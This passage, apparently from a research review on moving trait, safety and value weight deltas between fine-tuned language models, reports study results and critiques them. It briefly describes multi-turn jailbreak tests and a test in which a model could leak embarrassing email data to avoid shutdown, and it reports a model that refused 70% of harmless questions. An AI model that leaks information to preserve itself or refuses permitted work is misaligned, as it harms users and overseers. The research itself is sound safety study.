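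The merged vision models scored slightly lower on MMBench, a test of image understanding. Sun and colleagues call the drop minor and say that performance stayed largely the same across coefficients. If the trait delta were causing the drop, a larger coefficient should make it worse. A constant drop fits better with a part of the merge that stays fixed, such as the 0.6 weight or the trimming in TIES, though the 0.6 weight can be the cause only if the language part had a delta to weaken.

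### Medical, legal, coding and mathematics models

Playing Beethoven is mostly a way of talking, whereas people who fine-tune a model for a specialist domain usually want knowledge or skill, such as reading a scan report or fixing a program. There appears to be no published test of a trait delta on a medical, legal, coding or mathematics model, even in work from 2026.

The closest work uses a trait only in the model it came from. In *FOCUS*, Wang, Zhang and Chu (2026) extract "expert persona" vectors from a model, separate the parts that different domains share, and train a gate to select which persona to activate for each task. They report higher accuracy on financial, legal and medical benchmarks, but they don't test trait deltas transferred from a sibling model.

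*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) comes closer in method. It proposes converting an activation direction into a weight edit, without first fine-tuning a model to have the trait. Subtracting an edit should weaken its trait, and adding two edits should strengthen both traits. The paper describes these properties only within a single model and does not consider applying the edits to a specialist model.

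Some indirect evidence suggests that a trait delta would leave a specialist's skills intact. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between the hidden states of the source checkpoint and the trait models. Baines and colleagues report that their adapters, applied one at a time, did little or no harm to capabilities on tests that included GSM8K. When they combined five adapters, scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, mostly held up until the coefficients added up to about 2.

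All of these results come from models on which the traits were trained. A mathematics model's extra skill is stored in its own descendant delta, and the formula from the character tests would remove 40% of that delta. In a role-play model, this loss makes a character such as Hermione vaguer, but in a medical model it could lead to a wrong dose, and nobody has measured that effect. The limit of 2 on the coefficients isn't reliable here either, because it comes from adapters of roughly equal size, and a specialist's delta may be many times larger than a trait delta.

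Specialist models may also start from a different personality. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) used a multiple-choice Big Five test and found different trait profiles in versions of Llama-3-8B with different domain training. Weakening the domain training would shift that starting personality, as it does for Beethoven.

Tests should measure skill as well as the trait, because personas can raise or lower accuracy. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that prompting a model to act as an expert makes it worse at some kinds of task, and proposes training an adapter with a gate that leaves the model unchanged on those tasks. Wang and colleagues start from the finding that expert personas improve accuracy, but warn that poorly separated personas can make a model too aggressive in healthcare or too cautious in financial trading. Neither result predicts how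 high extraversion would affect a medical model, because an expert persona is not a Big Five trait. A direct test would give a medical model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both the interview and a medical exam before and after adding the high and low deltas, keeping the model's own fine-tuning at full strength.

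## Does the trait survive in models adapted to another language?

Sun and colleagues published complete trait scores for only two recipient models, both adapted to another language. One is the Korean model already described, and the other is Llama3.1-8B-Chinese-Chat, named only in a footnote. All ten trait deltas came from English dialogues, so their effect on these models has to survive a change of language as well as extra fine-tuning.

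### The Korean and Chinese scores

The researchers added each delta separately to each model and repeated the interview, using a published Korean version of the inventory for the Korean model. The table below shows the change from the unedited model in brackets. The retained effect is that change divided by the source checkpoint's change.

| Recipient and trait | Unedited | With high delta | Retained effect | With low delta | Retained effect |
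|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Korean** | | | | | |
| Openness | 4.46 | 4.60 (+0.14) | 18% | 3.10 (−1.36) | 62% |
| Conscientiousness | 4.00 | 3.38 (−0.62) | −50% | 2.38 (−1.62) | 99% |
| Extraversion | 3.15 | 4.44 (+1.29) | 77% | 3.00 (−0.15) | 18% |
| Agreeableness | 3.89 | 4.33 (+0.44) | 98% | 2.56 (−1.33) | 46% |
| Neuroticism | 2.58 | 3.13 (+0.55) | 30% | 2.25 (−0.33) | 89% |
| **Chinese** | | | | | |
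| Openness | 3.32 | 4.90 (+1.58) | 208% | 3.20 (−0.12) | 6% |
| Conscientiousness | 3.20 | 4.67 (+1.47) | 119% | 2.11 (−1.09) | 67% |
| Extraversion | 2.25 | 3.75 (+1.50) | 89% | 2.13 (−0.12) | 14% |
| Agreeableness | 3.11 | 4.22 (+1.11) | 247% | 2.22 (−0.89) | 31% |
| Neuroticism | 1.43 | 4.00 (+2.57) | 142% | 2.00 (+0.57) | −154% |

Eighteen of the 20 changes go in the intended direction. The high-extraversion delta keeps 77% of its effect in Korean and 89% in Chinese, while the low-agreeableness delta keeps 46% in Korean and 31% in Chinese. These percentages overstate the transfer because the deltas had a coefficient of 1.4 in the Korean model but 1 in the source checkpoint. The study gives no separate settings for the Chinese model, but they were presumably the same as for the Korean one.

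Two scores move in the wrong direction. The high-conscientiousness delta lowers the Korean model's conscientiousness score from 4.00 to 3.38, and the low-neuroticism delta raises the Chinese model's neuroticism score from 1.43 to 2.00. Sun and colleagues don't discuss either result.

The 0.6 weight on the recipient's own fine-tuning probably explains most of the Chinese exception. The unedited Chinese model scores lower than its ancestor on all five traits, so undoing 40% of its training should raise all five scores. If scores move in proportion, neuroticism would rise by 0.46 without any trait delta, which is most of the 0.57 in the table. The same effect makes the high deltas look stronger in Chinese and the low deltas look weaker. This estimate is rough because the ancestor's scores come from an interview in English.

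In Korean, the 0.6 weight would lower conscientiousness by only 0.14, so it can't explain a drop of 0.62. The published table may contain an error. The inventory has eight items on extraversion and nine on conscientiousness, so if the judge gives whole-number scores, averages from one pass should be multiples of 1/8 for extraversion and 1/9 for conscientiousness. But the edited Korean model's conscientiousness scores, 3.38 and 2.38, match 27/8 and 19/8, and its extraversion score, 4.44, matches 40/9.

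Swapping the edited models' scores in those two columns would make them fit the item counts. It would also remove the exception, because the high-conscientiousness delta would then raise the score from 4.00 to 4.44. But it would reduce the retained effect of high extraversion in Korean from 77% to 14%. The swap is a guess based on rounding, and only the raw answers could confirm it or rule it out.

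The same arithmetic casts doubt on Sun and colleagues' statement that they repeated all experiments five times. A single pass through the ten openness items gives a multiple of 1/10, so the unedited Korean model's openness score of 4.46 does look like an average of several runs. But all four openness scores for the edited models are multiples of 1/10, and all four of their agreeableness scores are multiples of 1/9, which would be an unlikely coincidence for five-run averages. The edited models may have gone through the interview only once.

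The scores have no error bars to show how much they vary between runs. Four of the 18 changes in the intended direction are 0.15 or smaller, about as much as a score would change if the judge rated one or two answers a single point differently.

### Comparing the high and low deltas

A better measure is a recipient's score with the high delta minus its score with the low delta. As in the comparison suggested for the characters, this subtraction should remove most of the effect of the 0.6 weight and the chatty style.

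| Trait | Source checkpoint's gap | Korean gap | Share kept | Chinese gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.94 | 1.50 | 51% | 1.70 | 58% |
| Conscientiousness | 2.87 | 1.00 | 35% | 2.56 | 89% |
| Extraversion | 2.53 | 1.44 | 57% | 1.62 | 64% |
| Agreeableness | 3.36 | 1.77 | 53% | 2.00 | 60% |
| Neuroticism | 2.18 | 0.88 | 40% | 2.00 | 92% |

The gap has the right sign for every trait in both languages, which is stronger evidence of transfer than the count of 18 out of 20. On average, the Korean model keeps 47% of the source checkpoint's gap and the Chinese model keeps 72%. Swapping the two Korean columns would leave the Korean average at 47%.

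Correcting for the difference in dose could lower these figures. At a coefficient of 1.4, the source checkpoint's own gap could be up to 1.4 times as large, so at equal doses the share kept would be between 34% and 47% in Korean and between 52% and 72% in Chinese. As with Beethoven, the merge had already moved these recipients 40% of the way back towards the source checkpoint, so a delta may have less effect on an intact Korean or Chinese model.

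The Chinese and Korean recipient models differ in more than their language, so the results don't show that personality transfers more easily to Chinese than to Korean. One model's weights may have moved much further from the ancestor's than the other's, and Sun and colleagues don't report the size of either descendant delta.

The study also tested whether the edited Korean model still follows instructions, using a version of AlpacaEval translated into Korean by a GPT model. Across a range of coefficients, the edited versions scored slightly lower than the unedited model, but their scores stayed about the same as the coefficient rose. As with the vision model, this suggests that the drop comes from a fixed part of the merge, such as the 0.6 weight. The study reports no such test for Chinese.

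### Traits or English wording?

Sun and colleagues take these results to mean that the deltas encode "underlying personality traits rather than language-specific lexical expressions". The scores are at least evidence against the simplest alternative, which is that the high-extraversion delta only makes the model more likely to write English words such as "party". A delta that did only that would have no effect on an answer written in Korean.

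But the study doesn't report what language the answers were in, and it includes no Korean or Chinese examples. Both recipient models can still answer in English. The merge weakens their training in the new language and adds a delta learned from English dialogue, and either change could make English answers more likely. If enough of the answers were in English, a delta that affected only English wording could raise the score.

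Even if every answer was in Korean, the delta might not be independent of language. Multilingual models seem to process some meaning in a form that several languages share, so an English delta could change this shared form while the recipient's own weights produce the Korean words. This would still be transfer, but it would depend on how much a given language shares with English. Training a second set of deltas on Korean dialogues, then testing both sets in both languages, would measure this. If the deltas encode the trait itself, each set should work about as well in the other language as in its own.

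The interview adds problems of its own:

- The Korean questionnaire comes from a validation study of older adults. A Korean item may be easier or harder to agree with than its English original, which changes the starting score and the room left to move.
- The judge's prompt, as printed, describes "many conversations in English" with the participant. Sun and colleagues don't mention a different prompt for the other languages.
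- The source checkpoint took the interview in English and the Korean model took it in Korean, so the retained effect mixes a change of model with a change of test.

The language of the judge's prompt could matter quite a lot. In *Chat Vector*, an earlier study of deltas across languages, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) report that an English system prompt gave poor results when they used GPT-4 to assess Korean models, so they wrote the evaluation prompts in each model's language. A judge that reads Korean less well might give more scores near the neutral 3, which would shrink every measured change and make the transfer look worse than it was. Interviewing the Korean model in English and the original trait models in Korean would separate the judge's effect from a real loss in transfer.

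### The Llama 2 chat delta

Huang and colleagues studied conversational behaviour and safety, not personality, so their results are only indirect evidence about traits. But they did measure how often their edited models replied in English.

They wanted to avoid repeating Meta's costly post-training in every new language. Meta had released Llama 2 both as a pretrained model and as a chat model, trained to follow instructions and turn down harmful requests. Subtracting the first from the second gives a chat delta. Huang and colleagues took the pretrained Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, trained it further on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text, and added the chat delta:

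θ(new) = θ(Llama 2, further trained on Chinese) + [θ(Llama 2 Chat) − θ(Llama 2)]

The coefficient is 1 and the recipient's Chinese training stays at full strength, so this is a test of plain addition. The personality study has no such test.

The test of instruction following used 80 questions translated into Chinese. GPT-4 rated each answer from 0 to 10, treating its own answers as worth 10. The model with the chat delta scored 7.03. When the same model was instead fine-tuned on about 80,000 Chinese pairs of prompts and answers, the conventional method, it scored 6.13. With both, it scored 7.37. Llama 2 Chat trained on Chinese scored 6.46, so adding the chat behaviour afterwards worked better than trying to preserve it through the Chinese training.

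The delta also reduced toxic language. Perspective API, an automatic text-scoring service, rated replies to translated prompts, about half of them chosen because they tend to provoke toxic language. The average toxicity score fell from 0.16 for the further-pretrained model to 0.07 with the delta, and the share of replies counted as toxic fell to an eighth of what it was.

To measure safety, a GPT-3.5 model judged replies to 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven areas. The table shows results for two of these areas and the share of safety replies that were in Chinese.

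| Traditional Chinese model | Replies in Chinese | Unsafe, insults | Unsafe, crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on Chinese pairs | 99.9% | 66.0% | 37.5% |
| Chat delta added | 62.6% | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Fine-tuned, then chat delta added | 100% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat, trained on Chinese and fine-tuned | 99.9% | 13.0% | 14.5% |

The model with both fine-tuning and the chat delta provides the study's best evidence that behaviour learned mainly in English can work in another language. The delta cut its unsafe replies about insults from 66.0% to 7.5%, and every reply was in Chinese. The delta did not reduce unsafe replies about physical harm, which went from 1.5% to 2.0%, but the fine-tuned model was already safe in that area.

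The result for the chat delta alone is harder to interpret, because more than a third of the replies were not in Chinese. The problem was worse in another recipient, Chinese-LLaMA 13B. With the full chat delta and no fine-tuning, only 20.9% of its safety replies were in Chinese, and 2.5% of its replies about insults were unsafe. With half the delta, 99.9% of its replies were in Chinese, but 47.5% of those about insults were unsafe. Much of the apparent safety with the full delta may therefore have come from the model switching to English.

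Adding the delta at half strength worked well on a version of Chinese-LLaMA already fine-tuned on Chinese instructions. All the replies were in Chinese, and 1.5% of those about insults were unsafe, compared with 5.0% without the delta. The Korean and Chinese models in the personality study had also learned to answer instructions in their own language, so they may be less prone to switching languages. But the merge added a delta learned in English at a higher strength and removed 40% of their own fine-tuning.

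Huang and colleagues also describe a conversation in which the user asks the model to remember a "lightning bolt". The model with fine-tuning and the chat delta recalled it later, although its Chinese fine-tuning data contained only single exchanges. Llama 2 Chat trained on Chinese failed to recall it. This is weak evidence because it comes from only one conversation.

The evidence that the delta leaves knowledge intact is weak. On a Traditional Chinese multiple-choice exam, a recipient model with 7 billion weights scored 25.91% before the delta and 26.93% after it. With four options per question, guessing would score about 25%, so the model had little measurable knowledge to lose.

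The results on language ability are more convincing. The 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Chinese scored 1.64 on the English questions, while the version with the chat delta scored 7.04. It also scored slightly higher on the Chinese questions, with 6.58 against 6.33.

The method also worked for Korean. With the chat delta, a Korean version of Llama 2 replied only in Korean and scored 6.08, compared with 4.15 for conventional fine-tuning.

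### When the vocabulary has changed

Developers often add tokens when they adapt a model to a new script, because a tokenizer built mainly for English may split one Korean or Chinese character into several pieces. The delta then no longer matches the recipient's embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, or its output layer, which turns the final activations into a score for each possible next token.

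Huang and colleagues ran into this problem with Breeze-7B, which MediaTek made by training Mistral-7B further on Traditional Chinese. They left the embedding and output layers out of the delta and added the rest, scaled by 0.5. The resulting model scored 7.77 on the Chinese questions, compared with 7.34 for MediaTek's own instruction-tuned version. So most of the useful change in that delta seems to be in the layers between the embedding and output layers.

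It is unknown whether the same holds for a trait delta. Personality shows partly in word choice, and some of that preference could be stored in the output layer. The simplest check, which needs no second language, would be to leave those two blocks out of the high-extraversion delta, add the rest to the source checkpoint, and see how much of the 1.68-point rise remains.

Some developers avoid the problem by keeping the old vocabulary. *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) describes a model trained further from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the source checkpoint of the personality study. It keeps the original tokenizer, and every number in the trait deltas has a matching weight in it. But the Macedonian training used a full corpus of text and a peak learning rate four times that of the trait training, so the model has probably moved much further from the source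 checkpoint than the trait models did.

### Cantonese and other languages with little data

The chat delta is most useful where instruction data is scarce. *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of arithmetic to make models follow instructions after they learn new languages, without using instruction data in those languages. *BYOL* (2026) merges an expert model for a low-resource language with a multilingual generalist, partly to keep the generalist's safety behaviour. Other researchers have transferred the weight changes from Turkish and Malagasy training between versions of Llama.

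*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account. About 85 million people speak Cantonese, but written Cantonese is scarce because formal writing in Hong Kong mostly follows Mandarin. The team trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 base models on 784 million tokens of Cantonese and Hong Kong-related text, then added the weight difference between Alibaba's chat model and its base model.

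On a set of multiple-choice tests mostly related to Hong Kong, the merged model with 8 billion weights scored 69.51, about 3% higher than Alibaba's chat model. The larger merged model, which has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token, scored 74.36, 1.94 points lower than Alibaba's version. Most of the loss was on an English test, where about 4% of the merged model's responses had trouble ending. The two merges used different kinds of chat model, so size may not explain the difference.

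Cheng and colleagues looked at the reasoning that both merged models write out before they answer, because multiple-choice scores don't show what language a model reasons in. Given a translated school maths problem, the smaller model reasoned in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, as Alibaba's version did. The larger one drifted from Cantonese into words and constructions shared with Mandarin. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the merged model inherits its reasoning language from the chat model, and that the extra Cantonese training influences it only slightly.

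The chat delta carried over a preference for a particular written language along with the ability to follow instructions. This casts doubt on the idea that a delta holds a behaviour separate from the language in which the model learned it. Cheng and colleagues got their models to reason in Cantonese only after further training that rewarded it. That training took 441 GPU-hours for the smaller model.

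A trait delta might carry English ways of expressing the trait into another language. The dialogues in Big5-Chat show how outgoing people talk in English. A Korean model with a delta trained on them might become blunter or more boastful while still writing fluent Korean. A judge working from an English explanation of extraversion might score it as outgoing, but a Korean reader might find it merely rude, because Korean speakers mark respect through honorific forms that English lacks.

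### Traits trained in one language and tested in others

No other published study appears to have tested a Big Five trait delta on a model adapted to another language. A simpler experiment is to train a behaviour into a multilingual model in one language and test the same model in others. This avoids transferring the delta to a different model, so only the language changes.

In *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on harmful English text and looked for bad behaviour in eight languages. They argue that circuits shared between languages can spread a safety failure from one language to another.

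*MET* (2026) measured moral reasoning, which is closer to a skill than a trait. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one language at a time and tested it in six. Training on Korean raised the Korean score by 9.8 points but lowered the Chinese score by 0.4, while training on Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8. Training on Korean or Hindi, which share a word order, raised the score in the other by 2.1 points. If traits behave the same way, an English delta may leave out much of what Korean training would have added.

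In *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models*, Malíčková (2026) trained adapters to make models ask probing questions instead of giving compliant answers, and tested this conversational style in seven European languages. The style carried over well to closely related languages and less well to more distant ones. The evidence is thin because there were just 18 prompts per language and the main measure was only whether a reply ended in a question mark.

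The widest comparison of languages is of activation directions, not weight deltas, so it applies to trait deltas only by analogy. Yoo, Rozen and Harris compared Qwen3-32B across 31 languages in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026). The direction for each language is the model's average activations as an ordinary assistant minus its average activations while playing roles such as an alien or a doctor.

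The cosine similarity between each resulting direction and the English one ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969 to each other, and two Swahili runs 0.886, so noise explains only part of the difference. Similarity to the English direction was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Chinese was an exception, at 0.62, perhaps because Alibaba trained the model on unusually large amounts of Chinese.

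The model also took on roles less readily in low-resource languages, where a judge model rated 38% of its replies as full role-play, compared with 82% in high-resource languages. Yoo and colleagues warn that the judge may be less reliable in some languages and that nobody checked the machine translations of their prompts. If the drop is real, a personality interview that asks the model to imagine being a person may work poorly in low-resource languages, regardless of the delta's effect.

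These differences in direction had a fairly small effect on behaviour. Yoo and colleagues steered the model in nine languages while prompting it to play an amoral character and help with harmful requests. Strong steering towards the assistant reduced harmful help by a similar amount whether they used the English direction or the language's own. Steering away from the assistant increased harmful help by 2.1 percentage points more with the language's own direction than with the English one. They also cite Kim and Kang, who found that directions for an "evil" persona transfer better from high-resource languages to low-resource ones than the other way round.

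## Do deltas for values and harmlessness transfer as well?

Researchers have added safety deltas to about thirty fine-tuned models, far more than have received a personality delta. The share of harmful answers nearly always falls, but a model can give fewer harmful answers by refusing more often, without any change in its values. There is almost no evidence on whether deltas for values such as honesty or fairness transfer to models other than the one that learned them.

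### Safety deltas on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning often weakens a model's safety, even when the training data is harmless. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, tried to repair the damage by adding a delta. They trained a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's chat model, on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracted the copy from the original:

δ(safe) = θ(chat model) − θ(chat model trained on harmful answers)

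They could have subtracted a model without safety training instead, much as Huang and colleagues did for their chat delta. But that difference would also have contained what the chat model had learned about being helpful.

The recipients were versions of the same chat model fine-tuned on Chinese, Hindi or English instructions, on code, or on school maths. The safety delta was scaled by 0.5, while their own fine-tuning stayed at full strength. GPT-4 judged the recipients' answers to 550 harmful questions. The table shows the recipients whose fine-tuning changed all the weights.

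| Recipient | Harmful answers | With safety delta | Task score | With safety delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 28.9% | 7.1% | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| Hindi | 8.0% | 1.3% | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| English | 34.0% | 9.4% | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Code | 27.0% | 3.9% | 18.3 | 17.7 |
| Maths | 12.9% | 1.8% | 31.4 | 31.8 |

The average fell from 22.2% to 4.7%. Since the original chat model scored 2.2%, the delta restored 87% of the lost safety. In recipients fine-tuned with LoRA adapters, it restored 65%, lowering the average from 33.6% to 13.2%. The 87% and 65% are not retained effects, because the paper gives no score for the copy trained on harmful answers.

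The 100 training questions came from the same set of 550, which may make the result look better than it is. But on HarmfulQA, a separate set of questions, the fully fine-tuned recipients fell from 10.6% to 1.5%, the same as the original chat model.

This experiment avoids the main weakness of the personality study, which reduced the weight on each recipient's own training to 0.6. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested DARE without the safety delta, and the average barely changed, from 22.2% to 22.0%.

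The delta was less effective in other languages. On a Vietnamese version of the questions, it reduced harmful answers from the fully fine-tuned Chinese and English recipients from 45.5% to 24.1%. The original chat model's rate was 10.2%, so the delta closed 61% of the gap. The Chinese results are less certain, because the scores for fully fine-tuned recipients with the delta exactly match the Vietnamese scores for LoRA recipients. One set is probably a copying error.

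Repairing safety may also be easier than adding a new trait, because every recipient came from a model that already turned down harmful requests. Bhardwaj and colleagues write a damaged recipient as

θ(recipient) = θ(ideal) − λ · δ(safe)

where λ is the amount of safety that fine-tuning removed. Adding the delta back with a coefficient close to λ would then cancel the damage. They assume this form rather than measure it, though anyone with the weights could check how far a recipient's descendant delta points against the safety delta. *LSSF* (2026) also describes a drift against the safety direction. Its method inverts the change made by harmful fine-tuning and adds only a low-rank part of the result to the damaged model. The high-extraversion delta had no such loss to reverse in Beethoven, whose ancestor was not especially outgoing.

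A more recent method makes models safer than they originally were. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) made one safety adapter for each of five models and reused it on four fine-tuned versions of that model. They weakened the safety of a copy of the aligned model, then trained a LoRA adapter on that copy until it answered harmful requests as the aligned model would. They kept the adapter only in the layers that reacted most strongly to harmful text compared with harmless text. For each fine-tuned version, they then tuned one coefficient per layer on a few safety examples.

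The recipients had learned narrow tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic or judging whether a film review is positive. This fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful answers from 32.2% to 39.9%, and the adapter lowered it to 28.4%. The reduction ranged from 21.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 4.4 for Llama-3-8B. Accuracy on the tasks stayed at about 90%.

Most of the safety benefit transferred without the final tuning for each recipient. With every coefficient fixed at 1, the rate for the Qwen2.5-7B recipients fell from 49.6% to 36.0% on one set of harmful requests, and tuning lowered it by only another 1.4 points.

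The adapter reduced the rate of harmful answers under both judges, but the absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. Beaver-dam-7B, a moderation model, marked about 43% of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models' answers as harmful before the adapter and 32% after it. Qwen3.5-Flash, judging 2,400 answers to a sample of the same requests, marked 80 (3.3%) as harmful before the adapter and 11 (0.5%) after it.

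### Subtracting two fine-tunes

A delta from a single fine-tune contains everything the training data taught, including the layout, length and tone of the answers. The ten trait deltas, for example, all seem to make the model chat like a person. A contrastive delta is meant to remove such side effects. Researchers train one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another away from it, then subtract the second from the first.

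Any two deltas can be written as a shared part c and an opposed part v:

δ₊ = c + v

δ₋ = c − v

δ₊ − δ₋ = 2v

If the two training sets have the same format and tone, most of what a model learns from them about format and tone should end up in c, which the subtraction removes. Any other difference between the sets stays in v. For example, if the harmless answers in the data also tend to be longer, the contrastive delta will probably make a model's answers longer.

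In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) did not make this separation. They fine-tuned small Llama models on two-option dilemmas to consistently put one value first, such as honesty over justice. They then subtracted the resulting delta from the original model to try to reverse the preference, but the model produced garbage.

The delta also included the ability to answer in the required format, so subtracting it removed that ability. Agarwal and Choudhury averaged the deltas of two models with opposite preferences to estimate the component c. They removed this component from the first delta, reversed what was left, and added some of c back. The resulting model answered properly and preferred justice.

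The cosine similarity between two opposite deltas roughly indicates how much they share. If they are equally long, the shared part accounts for (1 + cosine)/2 of their squared length. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) reports a cosine of −0.68 between its harmless and harmful deltas on Llama-3.1-8B, so the shared part is 16%. The ten trait deltas of Sun and colleagues had cosines above 0.3, so by the same formula a high and a low delta for one trait would share at least 65%. Subtraction would probably remove much more from those personality deltas than it does from preference vectors.

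The training method helps explain the gap. Liang's team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred of two answers to the same prompt more likely relative to the other. They trained the opposite model on the same texts with the labels swapped. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, trained their high and low models on separate sets of dialogues.

Liang and colleagues built contrastive deltas for helpfulness and harmlessness and added both to the checkpoint from which they had trained all four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the harmlessness score was 3.25 with the contrastive deltas and 1.27 with only the positive halves, and the helpfulness scores were 2.00 and 1.45, respectively. These scores come from trained scoring models and have no fixed maximum.

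The comparison isn't quite fair to the positive halves. At a cosine of −0.68, subtracting the negative half from the positive one gives a delta about 1.8 times as long as either half. The contrastive deltas therefore had a higher dose as well as less shared content, and the published comparison doesn't test the positive halves at the same length. All these scores also come from the source checkpoint, so they show that the method works there but not that the deltas transfer.

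Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, use a neutral control instead of an opposite. They started from Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 pieces based on it, some of them conversations about difficult decisions and others stories about a well-behaved AI. It also wrote a matching collection from a handbook on careful work that contained no moral values. Lowet and Kurzeja trained one LoRA adapter on each collection, from identical starting values, and subtracted the control:

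δ(values) = δ(constitution) − δ(careful work)

Applied alone, the control made models markedly easier to talk into harmful answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Subtracting it removes this side effect from the constitution adapter if the effect is equally strong there. If the effect is weaker there, the subtraction overcorrects, and part of the final delta just pushes models towards refusing.

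### A value or a habit of refusing?

A model that refused every request would score perfectly on a test made up only of harmful ones. The task scores in the two repair studies are only limited evidence against excessive refusal, because even an overcautious model is unlikely to refuse a question about school maths or a film review. A better test uses requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't include such a test in their main experiments, and Wang and colleagues leave excessive refusal to further checks.

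A second experiment by Liang's team shows how misleading a harmlessness score can be. The team rebuilt its deltas with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a model to earn high marks from a scoring model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the harmlessness score rose from 3.25 to 5.93 and the helpfulness score from 2.00 to 2.47. But the model now refused 70% of a set of harmless factual questions, compared with 10% for the DPO version, so anyone choosing by the two scores alone would have picked the model that refused most of these questions.

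A contrastive delta still has this problem if it contrasts refusing with complying. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) tested such a delta, made by training one adapter on stock refusals and another on stock phrases of compliance, then subtracting the second from the first. It compared this delta with an edit restricted to a circuit (a small part of the network linked to refusal), at strengths where both led the model to refuse harmful requests equally often. In almost every comparison, the model refused more harmless requests with the contrastive delta. This is roughly what one would expect, since the subtraction leaves mostly the tendency to refuse.

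The constitutional adapters are better evidence of a transferred value, because their training data contained no harmful requests. Lowet and Kurzeja trained them on pretrained models and then added them, without further training, to the developers' instruction-tuned versions of those models. Training directly on the instruction-tuned models gave no consistent advantage. Most of the published results are for Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model. They tested both a LoRA version of the adapter on it, which is a weight delta, and a version that acts on activations.

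The hardest attacks in the study spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The constitution adapters alone raised the share of these attacks that the model resisted by about 15 percentage points, and subtracting the control raised the gain to about 30. Lowet and Kurzeja also tried an activation direction that captures refusal. It protected the model less than a third as well, though both methods raised refusals of harmless requests by a similar amount, 10 to 18 points. When they varied the strength, the LoRA version offered a better trade-off than the refusal direction at every setting, while the activation version resisted more of these attacks than the refusal direction only at full strength or above. The much better protection for about the same number of mistaken refusals suggests that the adapters do more than make the model refuse more often.

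A test of the model's own conduct provides further evidence. The model had a simulated email account and could leak embarrassing information to achieve its goal or avoid being shut down. No user asked it to leak anything, so a habit of refusing requests would be of limited use. The adapters almost eliminated leaking and consistently did better than the refusal direction. But on a broader set of conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, the refusal direction also worked well, so those results are weaker evidence about values.

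The effects were smaller and less consistent in the other three model families, which included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the source checkpoint of the personality study. Claude models both wrote the training texts and judged the main tests of misconduct, so a judge may have favoured the style of behaviour the adapters had learned. The model may also have recognised that the email account was a test. Besides the increase in refusals, scores for coding and for using software tools fell.

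The adapters probably transfer both a broader disposition and some extra refusal. But a constitution covers much more than harmful requests, and the tests measure only part of it. They don't show, for example, whether the model became more honest about mistakes in its own work or fairer to two people in a dispute.

### Honesty, justice and political views

Dilemmas are a useful test because a model has to choose between two acceptable actions and can't do well by refusing. Agarwal and Choudhury collected 12,000 dilemmas, each a conflict between two of three values (honesty, justice and respect for other people's autonomy). In one, a teenager has to decide whether to tell their parents that a younger sibling is lying about homework.

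Before LoRA training, the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights mostly picked whichever option came first. Afterwards, they followed the intended preference in more than 98% of the test dilemmas and more than 90% of a set written by people. With the deltas reversed, the 3-billion-weight model in most cases reached at least 97% of the accuracy that direct training for the opposite preference would have given, but only 85% for honesty against justice in Hindi.

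Agarwal and Choudhury call this "task-vector transfer", but they rebuilt the reversed model from the same checkpoint they had trained the preference on, and didn't add the delta to a descendant. The dilemmas were in five languages, but they trained on each language separately, so these results don't show that an English value delta works in Hindi either.

They also found that preferences don't combine as one might hope. Adding a delta for honesty over justice to one for justice over autonomy should give honesty over autonomy, but the combined model chose almost at random. Suppose each value had its own direction in weight space, written h, j and a, and each delta were the difference between two of them. The sum would then work out neatly:

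(h − j) + (j − a) = h − a

If the three directions were equally long and at right angles, the two deltas would be 120 degrees apart, because the first points away from justice and the second towards it. Agarwal and Choudhury instead found the deltas nearly at right angles. The training seems to have produced a separate rule for each pair of values, not a general preference for honesty or justice. Such a delta could transfer well to a descendant and still change its answers only in the kind of dilemma used for training.

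Liang's team also made an honesty delta, using data about admitting uncertainty. Adding it to Llama-3.2-3B along with the helpfulness and harmlessness deltas raised the honesty score from −1.17 to 0.35. A delta for supportive counselling lowered the score from −1.17 to −1.86. The team again tested only the source checkpoint.

There is even less evidence for political values. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) used activation directions, not weight deltas, to steer models between individual-centred and group-centred moral concerns. Political ideology changed as expected in only 4 of 14 cases. However, the study measured ideology with a single question, and safety training may have taught the models to avoid stating a political position.

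No published study appears to have added a delta for honesty, justice, autonomy or political outlook to a specialist model, a role-playing model or a model adapted to another language. The constitutional adapters come closest, but they were added only to instruction-tuned versions of the models they were trained on, made by those models' own developers.

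## Does a trait learned before instruction tuning still work after it?

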